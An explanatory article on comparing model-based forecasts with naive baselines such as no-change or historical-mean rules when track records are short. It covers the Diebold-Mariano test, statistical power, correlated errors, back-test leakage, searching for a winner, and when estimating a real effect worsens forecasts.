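# Choosing between model-based forecasts and naive baselines when track records are short

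## The choice between a model and a simple rule

People who repeatedly forecast the same kind of quantity, such as a country's output, a firm's sales or the next AI system's score on a test, can usually choose between two kinds of method. A naive baseline is a simple rule that needs hardly any data, such as assuming that next year will be like this year or that growth will continue at its past rate. A model has several quantities that someone must estimate or judge, and its builder expects it to do better than the baseline because it draws on more information.

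A forecaster with hundreds of past forecasts from a model and a simple rule can easily choose between them by adding up each method's errors and taking the one with the smaller total. When only five or ten outcomes are known, luck can give the worse method the smaller total, but the forecaster still has to issue the next forecast.

Naive baselines can be hard to beat. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts examined across several businesses were no better than repeating the last observed value.

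### The naive baselines

Suppose a clinic treated 100, 104, 103, 109 and 114 patients in five successive years and wants a figure for the sixth. The usual baselines give these answers:

| Baseline | Rule | Forecast for year six |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Repeat the last value | 114 |
| Historical mean | Average all past values | 106 |
| Straight line through the end points | Add the average yearly change to the last value | 117.5 |
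| Constant growth | Raise the last value by the average yearly growth rate, 3.3% | 117.8 |
| Fitted trend line | Extend the line that lies closest to all five points | 115.9 |
| Base rate | Use the share of past cases in which the event happened | 75% chance of a rise (three rises in four changes) |

The University of New Mexico's *Introduction to Time Series Analysis* gives the formula for the third row as the last value plus h × (last value − first value) / (T − 1), where T is the number of observations and h is the number of steps ahead. Applying the same formula to the logarithms of the data produces a forecast with a constant growth rate.

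The two straight lines differ by 1.6 patients because they rest on different assumptions about last year's high count. The fitted line passes below the fifth point, at 112.6, so whoever extends it assumes that part of the count was noise that will vanish. Someone who extends the line through the end points starts from 114 and assumes that the whole count will last.

The historical mean and the no-change forecast differ in a similar way. Both are moving averages, which Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* defines as the plain average of the most recent m values. The no-change forecast uses m = 1, and the historical mean uses an m equal to the whole history. A small m makes the forecast respond quickly to real shifts, but also to noise.

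The historical mean is the best possible forecast when the data scatter randomly around a fixed level. The no-change forecast is the best possible for a random walk, a series in which every period adds a new random step to the last value. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) therefore concludes that no model can truly predict a random walk better than the no-change forecast, and that a model that scores better over some period has done so by chance.

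A claim that a model "beats the baseline" means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports results for two baselines that forecast AI systems' performance one month ahead on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Predicting no change gave a mean absolute error of 0.085, while predicting the historical mean gave 0.155. A model with an error of 0.12 would clearly beat the historical mean but do worse than the no-change forecast.

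The choice of baseline can have a subtler effect when every candidate is sensible. In *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, ChandraMohan (2026) tested two pretrained forecasting networks on hourly electricity demand. For forecasts a week ahead, one of them clearly beat the rule "same as this hour last week" in 21 of 30 cases. Against whichever simple rule had done best in an earlier validation period, it clearly won in only 14, and its median gain fell from 17.3% to 11.9%. On some test windows, though, the rule picked this way did worse than last week's value. Choosing the baseline before the outcomes are known is a sensible precaution, because someone who chooses it afterwards can pick one that makes the model look better or worse.

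Whether a trend line counts as a baseline depends on what it is compared with. Compared with a forecast of no change, it is a model, because forecasters must estimate its slope and assume that growth will persist. But a model that derives AI capability from computing power and research staff uses inputs that the trend line leaves out, so in that comparison the trend line is the simple rule.

A method is a baseline because other forecasts are compared with it, and it can still make strong assumptions. According to Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, a linear trend model assumes that the data vary randomly around a fixed line, so its stated uncertainty grows very little as it forecasts further ahead and is usually too small. For a random walk, the variance of the error grows in proportion to the horizon, so the typical error nine years ahead is three times the typical error one year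 ahead.

### Loss and the loss difference

Comparing two methods requires a penalty for being wrong, which statisticians call a loss. The usual choice is squared error, (outcome − forecast)². Suppose the clinic treats 118 patients in year six. The no-change rule forecast 114, so its error is 4 and its loss is 16. A model based on the district's population and doctors' referrals forecast 121, so its error is −3 and its loss is 9. The same formula works for probability forecasts, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

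Squared error gives large misses more weight than absolute error does, so the choice between them can change which method ranks first. If one method misses by 3 and 3 and another by 0 and 5, the first has the lower total squared error (18 against 25), but the second has the lower total absolute error (5 against 6). The forecaster should therefore choose an error measure that reflects the practical consequences of errors, and choose it before comparing the methods.

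The loss difference on one forecast is the baseline's loss minus the model's:

d = (outcome − baseline forecast)² − (outcome − model forecast)²

In year six, d = 16 − 9 = 7. A positive value favours the model. An advantage of taking the difference for each forecast, rather than comparing two separate averages, is that when an unusual year causes large losses for both forecasts, much of the loss cancels.

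Suppose the next three years bring loss differences of −9, 21 and 5. The mean over the four years is then 6, in the model's favour. The more the individual differences vary, the less reliable that mean is. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 12.3. Dividing it by the square root of the number of forecasts gives the standard error of the mean, 12.3 / √4 = 6.1, which is about as large as the model's advantage. The standard error estimates how much the mean would typically vary across different sets of four years drawn from the same process.

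The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of years, so the clinic needs four times as many years to halve it, 16 instead of four. The formula also assumes that the loss differences are independent, which is often untrue for forecasts of neighbouring years.

### Real-time records and back-tests

Strictly speaking, a track record consists of forecasts made before anyone knew the outcomes, together with those outcomes. A record of ten yearly forecasts takes ten years to build, so researchers often use a back-test, which can produce ten scored forecasts from twenty years of data in an afternoon. They cut the data off at some past date, fit the method to the earlier data, forecast the next value, and score the forecast against the actual value. Then they move the cut-off forward one period and repeat.

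Back-testing a method is a far better way to judge it than checking how well it fits the data used to build it. In an example from Duke University, a random walk with constant drift has a mean squared error of 0.89 on the 80 observations used for fitting and 1.02 on the 20 held back. But the held-back data are a fair test only if nobody has used them to choose the model. If a researcher tries ten variants, each exactly as accurate as the baseline, and keeps the one with the best back-test, luck alone will give the winner an average advantage of about 1.5 standard errors, assuming the variants' results are independent of one another.

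Information from the future can also slip in through the data. Hewamalage and colleagues list several ways this can happen. If an analyst smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it into earlier and later parts, the earlier part will carry traces of the later one. A supposed one-day-ahead forecast may use the day's full summary figures, which aren't available until midnight. A model that learns from many series at once may see a shock, such as a pandemic, in one series before it hits another.

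Back-tests of language models can mislead because the models learned from text written after the events they are asked to forecast. A model whose training data run into 2024 may recall whether a country entered a recession by the end of 2023. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the damage as the average amount by which the back-test understates the error the model would make using only information available at the time.

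How questions are selected can reveal their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a data set restricted to questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. A question with a 2036 deadline can resolve that early only if the event has happened, so anyone who knows the selection rule can infer the answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in that data set had this flaw, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial to forecast for a similar reason.

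These faults lower the model's measured loss but mostly don't affect the baseline's, because a no-change forecast has nothing to tune and uses no information from later events. Back-tests therefore tend to favour the model too much, by an amount that is hard to estimate, and a forecaster should give ten back-tested wins less weight than ten wins on forecasts made in real time.

A back-test doesn't make up for a shortage of data either. Duke University recommends holding back at least a fifth of the observations for testing when there are plenty, but a fifth of 20 observations allows only four forecasts to be tested.

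### Four policies

Whatever the record looks like, the forecaster needs a way of turning it into the next forecast. Four policies cover most of what people do:

1. Always use the baseline, whatever the record shows.
2. Use the model only if a significance test rejects the baseline, and otherwise stay with the baseline. This is the pretest rule.
3. Use whichever method has the smaller average loss so far.
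4. Use a weighted average of the two forecasts, w × model + (1 − w) × baseline, with w between 0 and 1. The forecaster can fix w in advance, at one half for instance, or let it depend on the record.

A significance test for comparing two forecasting methods assumes that they are equally accurate, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, the test rejects the assumption of equal accuracy if that would happen less than 5% of the time. The best-known version, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, divides the mean difference in loss between the two methods by its standard error.

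The policies that choose one method outright differ only in how large the ratio must be before the forecaster uses the model. A forecaster who follows the better record switches to the model as soon as the ratio is above zero. The pretest rule sets a threshold between 1.6 and 2.3, depending on the version of the test and the length of the record. A forecaster who always uses the baseline never switches, however large the ratio. Averaging has no threshold, and the weight w can change gradually as evidence comes in.

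At the clinic the ratio is 6 / 6.1, or about 1. Suppose the next no-change forecast is 130 patients and the model's is 138. Using the same four years of data, a manager who follows the better record plans for 138, one who applies the pretest rule plans for 130, and one who averages the two forecasts with equal weights plans for 134.

Economists disagree about whether to choose the forecasting method with the better track record by default or to require a test of predictive ability as well. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, consider it natural to choose the method with the better record, and worry that adding a test unduly favors the simpler method. Yet such tests are customary, and journals and referees often require them. In an earlier paper, *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test*, Costantini and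 Kunst had already criticized the test for starting from the assumption that two forecasting methods are exactly equal. They argued that this is hardly ever plausible, since reality is more complicated than either method, and that assuming it amounts to favoring the baseline.

The case for requiring a model to beat a no-change forecast by a clear margin is practical. A small lead over a few years is often luck, and a complicated model costs money to run and can fail in ways that a no-change forecast cannot.

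Averaging the two forecasts partly avoids the need to choose between them. In year six, the clinic's forecasts of 114 and 121 fell on opposite sides of the outcome, 118, and their average, 117.5, was closer than either. The average won't beat both forecasts every year, but its squared error can never exceed that of the worse one, so it is a cautious choice for someone who doesn't know which one is worse.

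### The running example

We can use one example to work out how much accuracy each policy loses. A forecaster has ten past forecasts from a baseline and ten from a model, all made in real time and independent of one another. Both methods are right on average, and their errors follow a normal distribution. The baseline's true mean squared error is 1.0 and the model's is 0.8. Only the ratio matters here. The model's mean squared error is 20% lower, and its typical miss is about 11% smaller.

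The two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean that they always move in step), because unforeseen events, such as a surprise recession, make both forecasts less accurate.

From these figures the behaviour of the loss difference follows. Its true mean is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. For normal errors its variance is

2 × (1.0² + 0.8² − 2 × 0.84² × 1.0 × 0.8) ≈ 1.02

so its standard deviation is about 1. The shared surprises help here: with uncorrelated errors the standard deviation would be 1.8, and the model's advantage would be harder still to see.

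Over ten forecasts, the standard error of the mean loss difference is 1 / √10, or about 0.32. The true advantage is only 0.2, so a test will usually miss it. The forecaster in the example knows neither the 0.2 nor the 0.84, and has only ten loss differences, some positive and some negative, to go on when making the eleventh forecast.

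## How little a short record can show

The Diebold-Mariano test is the standard way to check whether one forecast's lead over another reflects skill or luck, but it can rarely distinguish the two with only ten loss differences.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The test uses only the loss differences, so it works equally well for forecasts from equations, surveys or judgement, including probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The forecaster divides the mean difference by its standard error, as in the clinic example, and compares the ratio with a threshold from the normal distribution.

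A forecaster who only wants to know whether the model is better uses a one-sided test with a threshold of 1.645, which luck alone would exceed 5% of the time. A forecaster who also wants to detect a worse model uses a two-sided test, with a threshold of 1.96 in either direction.

The normal distribution suits long records. In a short one the standard error is itself a rough estimate, and the test finds too many false differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction with two parts. The forecaster first multiplies the ratio by

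√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

where h is the number of steps ahead. The threshold then comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. The one-sided threshold is 1.83 for ten forecasts and 2.35 for four.

The clinic's four loss differences were 7, −9, 21 and 5, with a mean of 6. The original test divides the sum of squared deviations by n to get the variance, which gives a standard error of 5.3 and a ratio of 1.13. For one-step forecasts the correction factor is √(3/4), or 0.87, which lowers the ratio to 0.98. This matches the ratio of about 1 found earlier by dividing by n − 1, because the two calculations always agree for one-step forecasts. If the methods were equally accurate, a ratio this high would occur about one time in five.

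The correction reduces the ratio more at longer forecast horizons. With ten forecasts made four steps ahead, the correction factor is 0.65, so the ratio shrinks by about a third before the forecaster compares it with the threshold.

The test mainly assumes that the loss difference has a constant mean and variance, and that the correlation between any two differences depends only on how far apart they are in time. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, considers this a useful approximation in many cases, partly because trends that affect both methods' losses can cancel out in the difference. He recommends plotting the differences to check, but a plot of ten points won't reveal much. If a forecaster rebuilt the model after the fifth forecast, for example, the ten forecasts are really two records of five, and the test will average them without detecting the change.

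### What ten forecasts can detect

In the running example, the model's true advantage is 0.2, and its mean lead over ten forecasts has a standard error of 0.316. Zero is 0.63 standard errors below 0.2, so by the normal approximation the model leads in about 74% of such records, and the baseline leads in the other 26% despite being the worse method.

Significance is much harder to reach. The lead must exceed 1.645 × 0.316 = 0.52, about one standard error above the true advantage, and it does so in only 16% of records. The corrected threshold lowers this to roughly 15%.

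The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power. Researchers often aim for 80%, and the record length that achieves it follows from

n = ((1.645 + 0.84) / 0.2)² ≈ 155

where 0.84 is the number of standard errors by which the expected lead must clear the threshold. That means 155 years of annual forecasts, or 39 years of quarterly ones, to detect a 20% reduction in mean squared error reliably. The same approximation gives the figures for other lengths:

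| Forecasts | Better model leads | Lead is significant | Smallest significant lead ÷ true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 12% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 74% | 16% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 81% | 23% | 1.8 |
| 40 | 90% | 35% | 1.3 |
| 80 | 96% | 56% | 0.9 |
| 155 | 99% | 80% | 0.7 |

The last column shows a less familiar problem, which is that significant results from short records exaggerate the model's advantage. With ten forecasts, a lead must reach 0.52 to be significant, so every significant lead is at least 2.6 times the true advantage of 0.2. The average significant lead is about 0.69, or 3.4 times the true advantage. A forecaster who gets a significant result will conclude that the model cuts the squared error by half or more, when it actually cuts it by a fifth. Publishing only significant results makes this worse, since readers never see the records in which the model's lead was small or negative.

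A record of ten fails the test 84% of the time when the model is better by 0.2, and 95% of the time when the two methods are equally accurate. A finding of "no significant difference" at this length is therefore very weak evidence that the model is no better.

### Why it helps when the rivals make the same mistakes

If the two methods' errors were unrelated, about 500 forecasts would be needed instead of 155. Suppose an unforeseen event adds 20 patients to the clinic's year, and that without it the baseline would have been too low by 4 and the model by 1. Their errors are now 24 and 21, and their squared-error losses are 576 and 441. The event adds 20² = 400 to each loss, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The losses still differ by 135. Of this, 15 is the difference there would have been without the event, and 120 is the event's 20 patients multiplied by twice the gap between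 the forecasts. A shared surprise therefore disturbs the comparison less when the two forecasts are closer together. If the errors in the running example had a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.84, about 60 forecasts would be enough.

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, measured how much this matters by simulation. He generated pairs of error series with the same true variance, choosing how strongly the two series correlated with each other and how strongly each correlated with its own previous value. For each pair he divided one sample variance by the other, and he repeated this for up to a million pairs. The ratio that only 5% of pairs exceeded is the smallest that a forecaster could call significant:

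| Errors of the two methods | 10 forecasts | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| Correlation 0.5 between methods | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Correlation 0.9 between methods | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 between methods, 0.5 with own previous error | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 between methods, 0.9 with own previous error | 2.31 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

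With ten forecasts and independent errors, one method's error variance must be more than three times the other's for the record to show a difference between them. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the required ratio falls to 1.69, but the better method's error variance must still be 41% lower. Few models improve on a sensible baseline by that much.

A 20% reduction corresponds to a ratio of 1.25. It becomes significant at a little over 40 forecasts when the correlation between the methods' errors is 0.9, at 160 when it is 0.5, and at more than 160 when the errors are independent. Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction typically needs more than 100 observations and that far fewer than 40 are unlikely to be enough for any comparison. He overstates the reductions his ratios represent, treating 1.45 as a 45% reduction when it is 31%, so his conclusion is somewhat too pessimistic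 for strongly correlated errors.

It is too optimistic in another respect, because these are the lengths at which an *observed* 20% reduction passes the test. In the running example, an observed lead of exactly 0.2 would pass at 68 forecasts, but a model whose true advantage is 0.2 will show a smaller lead about half the time. The test therefore has only 50% power at that length, which is why the calculation above gave 155 forecasts.

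Ashley also tried error distributions with fatter tails. For independent errors, the fatter tails raised the ratio needed at ten forecasts from 3.18 to 4.50. With a correlation of 0.9 between methods, they barely changed it (1.66 instead of 1.69), so the correlation matters much more than the exact shape of the distribution.

Results from real data are similar. Ashley re-examined forecasts of US stock prices from a simple time-series model and two naive baselines over 96 quarters, from 1975 to 1998. The model's mean squared error was 8% lower than that of a constant-growth forecast, a difference far from statistically significant. It was 16% lower than that of the no-change forecast, but even with 24 years of data this difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

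### When one forecast resembles the last

All these calculations for the running example assume that each loss difference is independent of the one before. Forecasts several steps ahead violate this assumption because the periods they cover overlap. For example, events in 2022 and 2023 affect both a forecast made in 2020 for 2023 and one made in 2021 for 2024. Even the best possible forecasts made h steps ahead have errors that correlate with those of forecasts made up to h − 1 steps earlier or later.

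Suppose each loss difference has a correlation of r with the next, r² with the one after that, and so on. For a long record the variance of the mean is then

(variance / n) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + …) = (variance / n) × (1 + r) / (1 − r)

and the record carries as much information as n(1 − r) / (1 + r) independent forecasts. This is the effective number of observations. With ten forecasts and r = 0.5 it is 3.3. (The formula is a little harsh for so short a record, and the exact figure is 3.8.) The chance of a significant result in the running example drops from 16% to 10%, and the 155 forecasts become 465.

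Overlooking the correlation makes the standard error too small. With r = 0.5, a test that should produce a false winner 5% of the time does so about 17% of the time.

The usual remedy is to add the estimated covariances between neighbouring differences to the variance before dividing by n. For forecasts two steps ahead, this means adding twice the covariance between neighbours. But covariances estimated from a short record are very inaccurate, and Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples* that the resulting variance estimate is often negative, which a true variance cannot be.

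This would happen to the clinic if its four loss differences came from forecasts two years ahead. Their variance is 113 and the covariance between neighbours is −63.75, so the sum is 113 − 127.5 = −14.5, and the test has no standard error to divide by. A common alternative gives the covariance half as much weight, which makes the sum 49.25 and the ratio 1.7 before the small-sample correction. Ignoring the covariance altogether gave 1.13, so with four data points the choice of formula affects the result about as much as the data do.

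Strong correlation defeats the test even in longer records. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated sets of 50 forecasts from two flawed methods. One used a helpful predictor but left out the series' average level, and the other forecast the average level and ignored the predictor. The more slowly the predictor changed, the longer the second method's errors lasted. With one common estimate of the standard error, the two-sided 5% test gave these results:

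| Predictor's correlation with its previous value | Finds a difference when there is none | Finds a difference when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 58.3% |
| 0.75 | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| 0.9 | 35.3% | 30.9% |

By the last row, the test finds a difference slightly more often when none exists. Other estimates of the standard error reduce false alarms but also reduce the test's power.

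Naive baselines are especially prone to this problem, because a forecast that never adapts can stay wrong in the same direction for years. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple model of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2% over the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the model's average loss was 0.135 and the baseline's was 1.418. Yet whether the difference was significant at 5% depended on how they estimated the standard error. Each quarter's loss difference had a correlation of 0.86 with the previous quarter's, so by the formula above the 44 quarters were equivalent to about three independent observations.

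A good model's advantage may therefore be less likely to reach statistical significance against a bad baseline than against a decent one. Coroneo and Iacone recommend checking how persistent the loss differences are before running the test. With only ten annual forecasts, that check would have very little power, so it seems safer to assume some correlation whenever the baseline is a fixed number or the forecasts overlap.

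### One extraordinary outcome

A single dramatic success is weak evidence under the test that a model is better, though it can persuade people. Suppose one of the n loss differences is a very large number D and the others are effectively zero. The mean is D/n and the standard deviation is D/√n, so the standard error is also D/n. The ratio of the mean to the standard error is therefore 1 however large D is, because a larger win increases both in the same proportion.

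Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove a general version of this result and give an example. They compared professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US output growth with a baseline of no growth. From 2000 to 2019, the test ratio was 7.27 in the professionals' favour. The professionals were then far more accurate than the baseline in the first three quarters of 2020, and their relative accuracy over the whole period improved. But adding those quarters lowered the ratio to 1.92, just below the threshold of 2.03.

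The paper recommends leaving such a brief disruption out of the main comparison and testing separately whether its loss differences are unusually large compared with those of ordinary periods. In simulated records of 80 forecasts with one abnormal period at the end, the separate test detected the largest disturbance 67% of the time, while the Diebold-Mariano test detected it 3% of the time.

Excluding exceptional periods is sound for a long record with an obvious break such as the pandemic. It is riskier for a record of ten outcomes, where removing one discards a tenth of the evidence and the forecaster can usually find a reason why an awkward year was exceptional. Any rule for exclusions has to be set before the outcomes are known. Excluding crises also leaves out the events that many users most want forecast.

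An unusual outcome can also make a difference between models appear significant. Ashley describes 16 quarters of consumption forecasts from two models of the US wheat market. One model's mean squared error was 19% lower than the other's, and the difference appeared significant at a level between 0.3% and 3%, which is remarkable for so short a record. Both models made a huge error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction was still 15%, but it was significant only at a level between 3% and 14%.

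Those ranges come from a method for short records that Ashley (1997) developed in *A New Technique for Postsample Model Selection and Validation*. It builds 100 artificial records by resampling the original errors, calculates a significance level from each by resampling again, and reports the middle half of the results. A wide range indicates that the significance level is itself unreliable. Ashley also found that the five to twenty periods researchers had typically reserved for testing were far too few to establish an improvement of 20% or 30%.

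### Searching for a winner

People often try several versions of a model and report the best. If ten versions are all exactly as accurate as the baseline, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty versions it is about 64%.

In the back-tests discussed earlier, the lucky winner led by an average of 1.5 standard errors. In a record of ten forecasts like the running example's, that is a lead of 0.49, while the model that really is better has an expected lead of only 0.2. A forecaster who picks the most impressive record from a large enough collection is therefore likely to pick a lucky method over a good one.

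The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of versions. With ten versions, each must pass at the 0.5% level, which raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.58. This keeps the chance of any false winner below 5%, but a model with the running example's true advantage would now pass only 3% of the time.

Dividing the significance threshold by the number of versions tried is stricter than necessary when the versions are similar, since ten similar models have fewer than ten independent chances of getting lucky. White's "reality check", published in 2000, allows for this similarity. The analyst subtracts each version's average lead over the baseline, so that no version is better than the baseline on average, then resamples the adjusted record many times and notes the best version's lead each time. The actual winner passes if its original lead is larger than the best lead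 in at least 95% of the resampled records. Hansen later refined the method, and Romano and Wolf extended it to identify every version that beats the baseline. All of these corrections work only if the analyst counts every version tried, including those that were abandoned.

Researchers running a back-test can also search over the date at which fitting stops and scoring begins. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, compared a baseline with a larger model whose extra predictors were useless. If a researcher tries every split between 10% and 90% of the data and reports the most favourable, a test at the 5% level wrongly favours the larger model 15% of the time with one extra predictor and nearly 22% with five. The most favourable split tends to come late, leaving only a short period for scoring. Searching only the splits between 80% and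 90% of the data still raises the error rate above 10%.

Real advantages, by contrast, show up most reliably when scoring begins early and the evaluation period is long. A reader who sees an impressive result from the last few years of a long data set should therefore ask why scoring starts there. Hansen and Timmermann propose calculating the p-value for every split and applying a stricter standard to the smallest one. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to count as significant at the 5% level.

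Researchers disagree about whether holding data back is a good way to compare models. Diebold argues that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, and that splitting the sample wastes information when the goal is to learn which of two models is correct. Hansen and Timmermann, in their 2015 *Comment* on Diebold's article, accept that held-back data give a weak test of whether an extra predictor belongs in a model, but they defend the practice for judging forecast accuracy, partly because it makes cheating harder.

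One set of simulations used 50 observations of pure noise and a pool of candidate predictors. When models were scored on the same data used to fit them, a search through combinations drawn from 25 predictors produced a false winner more than 70% of the time. When models with four predictors were scored on new data, the chance of a false winner reached 5% only once the pool had grown to 20 predictors, which allows 4,845 combinations.

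A model that has to estimate useless coefficients forecasts new data worse than a baseline that correctly leaves them out. This disadvantage protects against false winners, because luck has to outweigh it before the model can appear better. Methods with nothing to estimate, such as ten people's hunches, lack this protection. It also weakens when an analyst compensates for the larger model's estimation noise, as Clark and West (2005) propose in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* for cases where the baseline is a special case of the model.

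## Why a sound model can forecast worse than a simple rule

A model can have exactly the right form and still forecast less accurately than a baseline that omits a real effect. The forecaster has to estimate the model's coefficients from limited data, and the errors in those estimates carry over into every forecast. If the omitted effect is small, leaving it out can add less error to the forecast than estimating it badly.

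### The break-even point

Suppose the clinic's patient numbers have a true average growth of 2 a year, and the yearly changes vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 6. The no-change rule ignores this growth. Another model adds the average past change to the last value, which is the correct form for these data. The forecaster has seen four yearly changes.

Neither method can predict the random part of next year's change, which adds 6² = 36 to the expected squared error of both. The baseline also leaves out the clinic's growth, which adds 2² = 4, for a total of 40. The model includes the growth, but its estimate has a standard error of 6 / √4 = 3, which adds 3² = 9, for a total of 45, so the baseline forecasts better on average even though it omits real growth.

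For true growth μ, standard deviation σ and n past changes, the expected squared errors are:

baseline: σ² + μ²

model: σ² + σ²/n

The expected squared errors of both forecasts include σ². Dividing the remaining terms by σ²/n, the sampling variance of the estimate, gives θ² for the baseline, which omits growth, and 1 for the model, which estimates it. Here θ = μ / (σ/√n) is the signal strength, the true size of the coefficient divided by its standard error. The baseline forecasts better whenever θ is below 1. At the clinic θ is 2/3, so the baseline's term is 0.44 and the model's is 1. After nine yearly changes, the standard error falls to 2 and the methods tie. After sixteen, the model's expected squared error is 38.25 and the baseline's is 40.

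In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, McCracken (2019) compares the same two forecasts, zero and an estimated average, on artificial data designed to make them equally accurate. When the observations are independent, he only has to set the true average equal to the standard error of the estimated average.

The result carries over to regression models with an extra predictor. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, show that for one-step forecasts with a constant error variance, the model's expected advantage is approximately (θ² − 1)σ²/n. Earlier work had established the break-even condition under stricter assumptions, including normally distributed errors. Clark and McCracken checked their approximation on simulated monthly stock returns, using 240 months of data and an error variance of 18. A useless predictor raised the model's squared error by 0.094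 relative to the baseline. There was no detectable difference when the coefficient was at its break-even value, and when it was about 30% larger, the model's squared error was 0.086 lower than the baseline's.

These differences are around half a percent of the error variance, so a forecaster with 240 observations loses little by choosing wrongly near the break-even point. With ten observations, estimating one useless coefficient adds about a tenth of the error variance.

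Each further coefficient adds 1 to the estimation error. If the predictors are uncorrelated, a model with k extra coefficients forecasts worse than the baseline when the sum of their squared signal strengths is below k. Correlated predictors need a more complicated sum, but the threshold is still k. For example, if one of five extra coefficients has a signal strength of 2 and the other four have 0.4, the squares add up to 4.64, so the baseline narrowly beats the full model even though all five effects are real. A model with only the strong predictor would comfortably beat the baseline, because including that predictor removes 4 from the error and estimating its coefficient adds only 1.

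The same calculation applies when someone judges a quantity instead of fitting it to data. If an expert's guesses at the clinic's growth typically miss by 3 patients, they add as much error to the forecast as a fitted estimate with a standard error of 3.

### A real effect may not help the forecast

The usual test of a coefficient divides the estimate by its standard error and rejects the value zero if the ratio lies beyond 1.96 in either direction. At the break-even point this ratio varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 1, so it passes the threshold only 17% of the time. The normal approximation gives these figures for other signal strengths:

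| Signal strength | Cost of omitting the effect | Cost of estimating it | Better forecast | 5% test finds the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Baseline | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | Baseline | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie | 17% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | Model | 32% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Model | 52% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | Model | 85% |

A significance test can mislead a forecaster in both directions. At a signal strength of 1.5, the model is the better choice, but about two-thirds of samples show no significant effect. At 0.5, the effect is real and a large enough sample would detect it, but including it makes the forecast worse.

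A forecaster who wants evidence that the model will forecast better can test against the break-even value instead of zero. Clark and McCracken calculate that for one extra coefficient, this raises the two-sided threshold from 1.645 to about 2.28 at the 10% level and from 1.96 to about 2.65 at the 5% level.

Clark and McCracken added each of 16 candidate predictors of US stock returns from 1956 to 2002 to a baseline that contained only a constant. In ordinary one-sided tests at the 10% level, seven appeared to predict returns a month ahead. None passed the stricter test, which uses the break-even value instead of zero. Companies' net issuance of shares, for example, had a ratio of 2.14, which gives a significance level of 1.6% against zero but 12.7% against the break-even value. For returns over twelve months, only the return on long-term bonds passed the stricter test.

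Failing the stricter test is weak evidence that the other predictors are useless for forecasting, because good models often fail it. In the simulations with 600 months of data and a signal strength of about 2, where the model clearly should be used, the model passed only 37% of the time.

### Two meanings of equal accuracy

When two forecasts come from estimated models, "equally accurate" can mean two different things. Write b for the true coefficients and b̂ for the estimates that the forecaster actually has. The two null hypotheses are:

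| | Equal accuracy at the true values | Equal accuracy as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Expected loss difference is zero when both methods use b | Expected loss difference is zero when both methods use b̂ |
| At the clinic | True only if growth is zero | True if growth equals its standard error |
| What a rejection supports | The extra effect exists | One method forecasts better with this much data |

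West formalised the hypothesis about true coefficient values in 1996, building on the Diebold-Mariano test. The test is difficult to apply to nested models, where the baseline is the larger model with some coefficients set to zero. If those coefficients are truly zero, the two models make identical forecasts at the true values, so the loss differences and their variance are all zero and the test statistic is zero divided by zero. With estimated coefficients, the ratio exists but doesn't follow a normal distribution. Clark and McCracken (2000), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, derived the correct distributions for one-step forecasts and tabulated the thresholds.

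With those thresholds, a test can reject equal accuracy in favour of the larger model even though the smaller one had the lower squared error in the same record, as Clark and McCracken (2011) point out in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*. This seemingly absurd result makes sense as a claim about how accurate the models would be with unlimited data for estimating their coefficients.

In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2003) argue that forecasters need the hypothesis about estimated coefficients. They compare whole forecasting methods, including how the forecaster estimates the model and which stretch of data they use. This is surely right for anyone choosing the next forecast, because that forecast will use estimated coefficients. The hypothesis about true coefficients is useful to researchers who want to know whether an effect exists.

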